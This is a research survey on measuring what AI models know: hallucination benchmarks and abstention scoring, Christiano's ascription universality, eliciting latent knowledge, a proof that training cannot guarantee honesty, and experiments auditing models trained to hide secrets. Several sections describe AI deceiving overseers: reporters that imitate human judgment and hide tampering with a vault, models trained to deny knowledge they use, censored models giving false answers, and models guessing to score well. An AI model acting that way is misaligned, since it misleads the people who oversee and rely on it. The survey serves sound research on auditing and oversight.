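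"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing to the way they are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

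Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that was 75% sure would then average 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 by answering, so it should abstain. The same model should answer if the target is 50%, because a wrong answer then loses only one point. They consider it impractical to base the penalty for a general test on real harms, because these vary so much between uses, though a hospital with one task could do so more easily.

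### Scoring what a model knows and when it abstains

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), by Jason Wei and colleagues, is a benchmark of short factual questions, each with one correct answer. It grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The share of all questions that a model answers correctly measures how much it can recall, and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly gives some indication of whether it abstains at the right times. Wei and colleagues also suggested a combined score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer.

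Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted this rule with a penalty of one point. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in health, law, business, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, and "25" is only partly correct. The score is

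100 × (*correct* − *incorrect*) / *all questions*

Scores range from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100, for one that gets everything right. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that always abstained when it lacked the answer would have a rate of zero.

The models could not use search or other tools, and they were told that abstaining was better than being wrong. Still, all but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions at launch, though none got more than 39% right. This fits the view that training had made them prone to guessing, but it doesn't show that the scoring of earlier tests was the cause.

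Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% right, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which implies a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but guessed much less often, and its score works out at about −6.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Some of the improvement came from models getting better at declining to answer when they didn't know, rather than from knowing more. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56% of questions correctly and scored 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 55% correctly but scored 33, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

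Version 1.1 of the benchmark launched in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it 3,000 questions, and the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score. The published figures imply roughly these results:

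| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Incorrect | 22% | 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 10% | 36% |
| Score | 68 − 22 = 46 | 59 − 5 = 54 |

Which model did better depends on the penalty. With a penalty of half a point, Fable would score 57 and Carbon 56.5. With a penalty of nine points, Carbon would score 14 and Fable −130. Both models might have answered differently if their instructions had stated these penalties. A doctor who checks every answer might prefer Fable, while a hospital that acts on answers without checking them should probably prefer Carbon.

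A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth at launch. A low hallucination rate also doesn't require much knowledge. On a leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained from most of them. Coverage and abstention therefore need separate figures, which Artificial Analysis now uses in its general index of model intelligence.

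### Gaps that no question covers

These benchmarks measure how a model responds to questions. At the clinic, nobody had thought about allergies, so nobody would have asked about them. A model could say "I don't know" whenever it should and still never mention that an allergy might matter.

Tests can also miss gaps because of how their questions are chosen. Jackson and colleagues used published sources and required short, exact answers, so their test excludes facts that nobody has discovered and most facts about individual patients. It also doesn't test whether a model can recognise a case unlike anything in the textbooks. A score of 100 would show that a model could recall the answers to those questions, and would be good evidence that it could answer similar ones, but it would not show that the questions covered everything relevant to a doctor's work.

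Turing's estimate gives some information about gaps that no one has thought of. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 reports of drug reactions, and 30 of them each describe a kind of reaction found in no other report. The chance that the next report will describe a kind not yet seen is then about 3%. A system whose possible answers are only the kinds already seen should therefore add "something else" and give it a probability of about 3%.

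The estimate assumes that new reports come from the same source as the old ones and that people report what happens. If doctors routinely mistook one drug reaction for a symptom of the disease, it would never appear in the reports. It would then add nothing to the 3%, and the hospital would not know about it.

### What search tools change

A model that can search doesn't need every fact in its parameters. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Search may also not help with reasoning errors, such as when DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one.

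A model still needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues note that it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently. It also needs to recognize when its own answer is doubtful, or it will search when it already knows the answer and fail to search when it doesn't.

An empty search result is evidence that something doesn't exist only to the extent that the source would have listed it. If an airline's booking system has no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, a traveller can't book one, so the list can safely be treated as complete. A database of drug side effects, however, contains only what doctors have noticed and reported. If it contains no reports of liver damage from a new drug, the drug may be safe for the liver, or it may be too new for anyone to have noticed the damage.

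Search can't find an allergy that nobody has recorded, but a system that can question the patient or order a skin test might.

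## Checking a system that knows more than its examiners

Doctors can read the result of a skin test themselves. But if a model comes to know more than its doctors, they won't be able to check some of what it tells them, and nobody will be able to list all the relevant facts to test it against. One alternative is to define completeness by comparison, asking whether one system knows everything another does. A hospital could then try to build an examiner that knows everything its model knows.

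### Knowing everything that another system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any simpler computation. He called this property ascription universality, because the definition depends on how people ascribe beliefs to computations. They ascribe beliefs to the question-answering system, which can serve as an overseer, by asking it questions and taking its answers as its beliefs. This wouldn't work if the system lied, but the hospital wants an honest overseer anyway.

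The computation it oversees could be any program, including one that answers falsely or doesn't answer questions at all. Christiano lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- **From its answers.** People can take the answers at face value, or work out which beliefs about hidden facts would explain them.
- **From what it optimises.** If a chess program is trying to win, its moves suggest what it believes about the position, or about how much a pawn is worth.
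- **From what its behaviour depends on.** If a program outputs 1 when given 83, and would have output 0 if 83 had not been prime, then it knows that 83 is prime.

The last method resembles Nozick's test for knowledge and is hard to apply to facts that could not have been false, such as 83 being prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make the method precise. He also allowed people to ascribe different beliefs to one program in different conditions, for example if it answers differently in Spanish and English.

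Christiano didn't choose between these methods of ascribing beliefs to a program, but required the overseer to be at least as well informed as the program under every reasonable one. Silly ascriptions do little harm because the overseer can easily match them. If someone says that an adding machine has beliefs about what pleases God, for example, the overseer doesn't need to know much to be as well informed as the machine. Beliefs are hard to match only when the program has done substantial computation to make them accurate.

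"Better informed" is harder to define, because someone who is better informed can still be less accurate about some things. At the clinic where a fifth of patients are ill, a positive blood test raises the probability of illness to 53%. If a patient who tests positive is actually well, a doctor who has seen the result is better informed than one who hasn't, but her estimate is further from the truth.

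Christiano therefore introduced a judge, who has beliefs of their own. One forecaster's beliefs dominate another's if, for every quantity *X* and every piece of information Φ,

*E*[*X* | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)]

*E* is the judge's expectation, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are those of the two forecasters. *X* can be any quantity with upper and lower limits, and Φ can be any reasonably simple fact about what the forecasters expect. The left side is the judge's estimate of *X* after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge then expects the first forecaster's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, the judge will adopt the first forecaster's estimate on hearing it, whatever the second forecaster thinks.

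Suppose Ben uses only the blood test to forecast whether the clinic's patients are ill, and Cara uses only the scan. The judge knows how accurate both tests are and that their errors are independent, but sees only the forecasts.

| Blood test | Scan | Ben's forecast | Cara's forecast | Judge's estimate after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| positive | negative | 53% | 9% | 31% |
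| negative | positive | 3% | 94% | 65% |
| negative | negative | 3% | 9% | 1% |

Neither forecaster dominates the other, because the judge's estimate in the last column differs from both of theirs. If Cara also sees the blood test and combines the results correctly, her forecasts will match the last column. She then dominates Ben, because the judge has no reason to listen to him. The equation holds even if the judge hears only that Ben's forecast is 53%. Cara's forecast must then be either 99% or 31%, and the judge expects it to average 53%, which is also the judge's own estimate.

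Cara dominates Ben here because she has more data. Christiano was more interested in systems that draw better conclusions from the same data, which the definition also covers. If both forecasters saw both tests but Ben combined them badly, a judge who trusted Cara's arithmetic would still find that she dominates him.

The result depends heavily on the judge. If the judge has seen a biopsy that proves the patient is ill, the judge's estimate is 100%, so Cara can't dominate anyone unless she has seen the biopsy too. A judge might also trust only one of two programs that give the same answer, if one calculated it and the other contained a lucky guess. Christiano thought a better definition might replace the judge with the idea of justified belief, but he noted that philosophers had long worked on similar problems without producing what he needed.

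Christiano argued that the judge's trust is still useful. If the program plans to trick the overseer, a judge who trusts the overseer in this way won't expect the plan to succeed. A reader of the post objected that a poorly informed judge's trust shouldn't reassure anyone who knows more. Christiano replied that if people would expect good results from an AI system when they knew little chemistry, they should be fairly happy to learn this, even though the system might still cause an accident that a chemist would have foreseen. The objection seems serious for a hospital whose doctors know less than its model.

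No fixed overseer could dominate every program, since someone could always write a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore let the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the program it examines, and hoped that the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the program. One candidate overseer was a debate between AI systems with a human judge. He doubted that any of his practical candidates would work without additional ideas.

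He also conceded that he couldn't say exactly which ascriptions are reasonable. His guiding idea was that the difficult computation shouldn't happen in the ascription itself. Someone who factors 8,051 and then credits the factors to a calculator displaying 8,051 has clearly broken this rule. A less clear case is a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The positions of the atoms may determine whether Alice is annoyed with Bob, but it is unclear whether the program believes that she is.

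*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* raises a different objection, that the two definitions don't match. One is Christiano's, which compares an overseer with other programs. The other calls a system universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs people could ascribe to it. A streetlight that turns on in the dark seems to meet the second definition because its only belief, about whether it is dark, is explicit, yet it would be useless as an overseer.

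The definitions are related, because the streetlight's test amounts to checking whether a system's stated beliefs dominate everything else one could ascribe to it. A hospital might want both properties, because an examiner that knew everything the model knew could catch its mistakes, and a model whose answers contained everything it knew would need less examining.

### The guarded vault

To study how a model could be trained to give such answers, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the vault's owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system predicts what the camera would show for each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

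A video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because the chosen actions might let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on always having enough sensors to catch a system that was searching for ways around them.

If the system accurately predicts the video from a camera that someone has tampered with, something in its calculations presumably reflects the tampering. The owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, to the system. The reporter answers questions using the same internal calculations that produce the prediction. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

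Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. For example, the system may keep track of what is at every point in space, and the reporter finds the point with the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer correctly wherever people can tell what happened. When the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

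If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Even if the labels are perfect, the direct translator gets no higher score for answering honestly.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to separate the two reporters:

| Proposed remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that other people wouldn't notice, and labels the results. | The reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks for every trick that a human could devise but misses tricks that depend on physics no human understands. |
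| AI assistants help people to learn more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. | Explaining everything that the vault's system has learned could take far more computing than training it did. |
| People adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. | The best model may have no concept of a diamond, so people couldn't use it to answer the question. |

The last failure, in which the system divides the world into different things from the ones people talk about, is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues didn't show that training would produce a human simulator. They rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure, because they wanted one that would keep working however capable AI systems became. In December 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding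 why the problem was hard.

### Why perfect feedback isn't enough

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee an honest system. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has recorded whether the sun was shining, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it.

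Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, meaning they can't observe it directly and can at most infer it. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The developers can check answers about temperature against the report, but answers about sunshine only against their own best guess.

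Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 60%, the honest answer is "sunny", even if that turns out to be false. An AI is robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its goal under every change in circumstances. For example, if its goal is to be right about the weather and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

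If an AI is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, honesty and truthfulness coincide. This follows from Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that adaptable agents must learn how their environment works. Developers could therefore try to train an AI to be honest by rewarding true answers, but they can only reward answers they judge to be true.

Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny, but on dry days with a certain wind pattern the sun shines only 40% of the time. The AI has learned this, so its honest answer on those days is "not sunny". The developers mark "sunny" as correct, so the AI gets full marks only by predicting their mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the AI can't predict which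 answers the developers will mark wrongly.

The main theorem covers developers who make no mistakes at all during training. Its proof can be followed with the same weather reporter:

1. In training, every warm, dry, still day is sunny. The developers assume that such days are sunny, so their marks are always correct.
2. Two goals therefore call for exactly the same answers in training. One is to give the true answer, and the other is to match the developers' judgment.
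3. Imagine an AI that is excellent at matching the developers' judgment in all circumstances. It gets full marks in training, as an honest AI does.
4. If the training method is indifferent between AIs that do equally well, it may produce either of them.
5. Later, smoke from a wildfire hides the sun on a warm, dry, still day. The AI can tell from a slight irregularity in the temperature readings, but the developers can't. An honest AI answers "not sunny", while the one that matches their judgment answers "sunny".

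Adding smoky days to the training data would fix this example. But the theorem still applies if the developers would be wrong in any circumstances that training doesn't cover. Payments like those that reveal a forecaster's beliefs about rain wouldn't help either, because somebody has to find out whether it rained before paying.

This proof relies heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion follows almost at once from that definition, but the theorem doesn't show how likely the dishonest AI is. Perhaps training tends to favour simpler computations, and reporting a belief is simpler than predicting a person's judgment. The developers would then have a reason to expect honesty, but they would need evidence beyond the marks to support it.

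Some of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and every question refers clearly to one of those variables. The AI is never wrong about its own observations. The evaluators reason from a correct model of the world and make mistakes only because they can't observe everything. Dropping these assumptions would probably not make honesty easier to guarantee. The results about capable AIs also require that an answer doesn't change the facts it is about, so they don't cover a clinic that phones patients because a model predicts they will miss their appointments.

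The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals. Two AIs can give identical answers throughout training but calculate them differently, like the supply robot that used a probability and the one that used a card. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might use what they find inside a system as feedback in training. This approach could face a similar difficulty, because truth probes also learn from people's labels.

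### Recovering what a model was trained to conceal

Researchers can test such methods on models whose secrets they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. The third followed encoded instructions hidden in its prompt. In separate tests, the models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had been directly given the same information.

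A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The best methods used only text from the secret-keeping models. They succeeded over 90% of the time for gender and for the hidden instructions, but did poorly on the secret words. These results aren't directly comparable, since the auditor could get the gender right half the time by chance, and had five guesses at each instruction but only one at each word.

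Methods that read activations also helped, though less. Cywiński and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. When someone asks directly for the secret word, the activations may contain nothing about it, even though the parameters still hold the information. An examiner who looks only at the current activations can therefore miss much of what the model has learned.

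Methods that read activations had looked better in earlier results. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, from the same group, reported that both kinds of method were effective on a secret-word model. But while working on the later paper, the group found that training on little besides a secret had left unusually obvious traces of it in the activations. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, the secret words became much harder to recover.

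Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. These readers had never seen activations from a secret-keeping model, but they still did better than earlier methods of reading activations:

| Secret | Best earlier method using activations | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 52% | 59% |
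| Secret word | 4% | 21% |

The best text-only methods remained well ahead on the hidden instructions. Results on secret words vary greatly with the details of the test. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports average success rates of 79% for an activation oracle and 73% for a method that looks up similar activations in a stored collection, without any training for the task. A third method, which breaks activations into separate features, averaged 51%. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that their reader did better on secret words when given the activations for a single token instead of the whole text.

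A reader that is a trained network may have gaps of its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from secret-word models can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, even though one might expect that training to make it better at the task. If such an oracle found nothing, its users couldn't tell whether the model had no secret or the oracle had missed one. It would help if the oracle's confidence matched its accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests this using 20 models with known secret words.

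Researchers created all these secrets for their experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a case that they did not create. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, and Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones. Several methods reliably increased the share of truthful answers, and the strongest also worked on much larger models. A censored model asked to classify its own answers as true or false detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

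These results are encouraging, but people already knew the answers and could understand them. None of the experiments involved anything like tampering that depends on physics no human understands. The auditors in the 2025 experiments also knew that there was a secret and what kind it was. A hospital examining its own model would know neither. Even after finding one thing the model had left out, it wouldn't know whether there was another.
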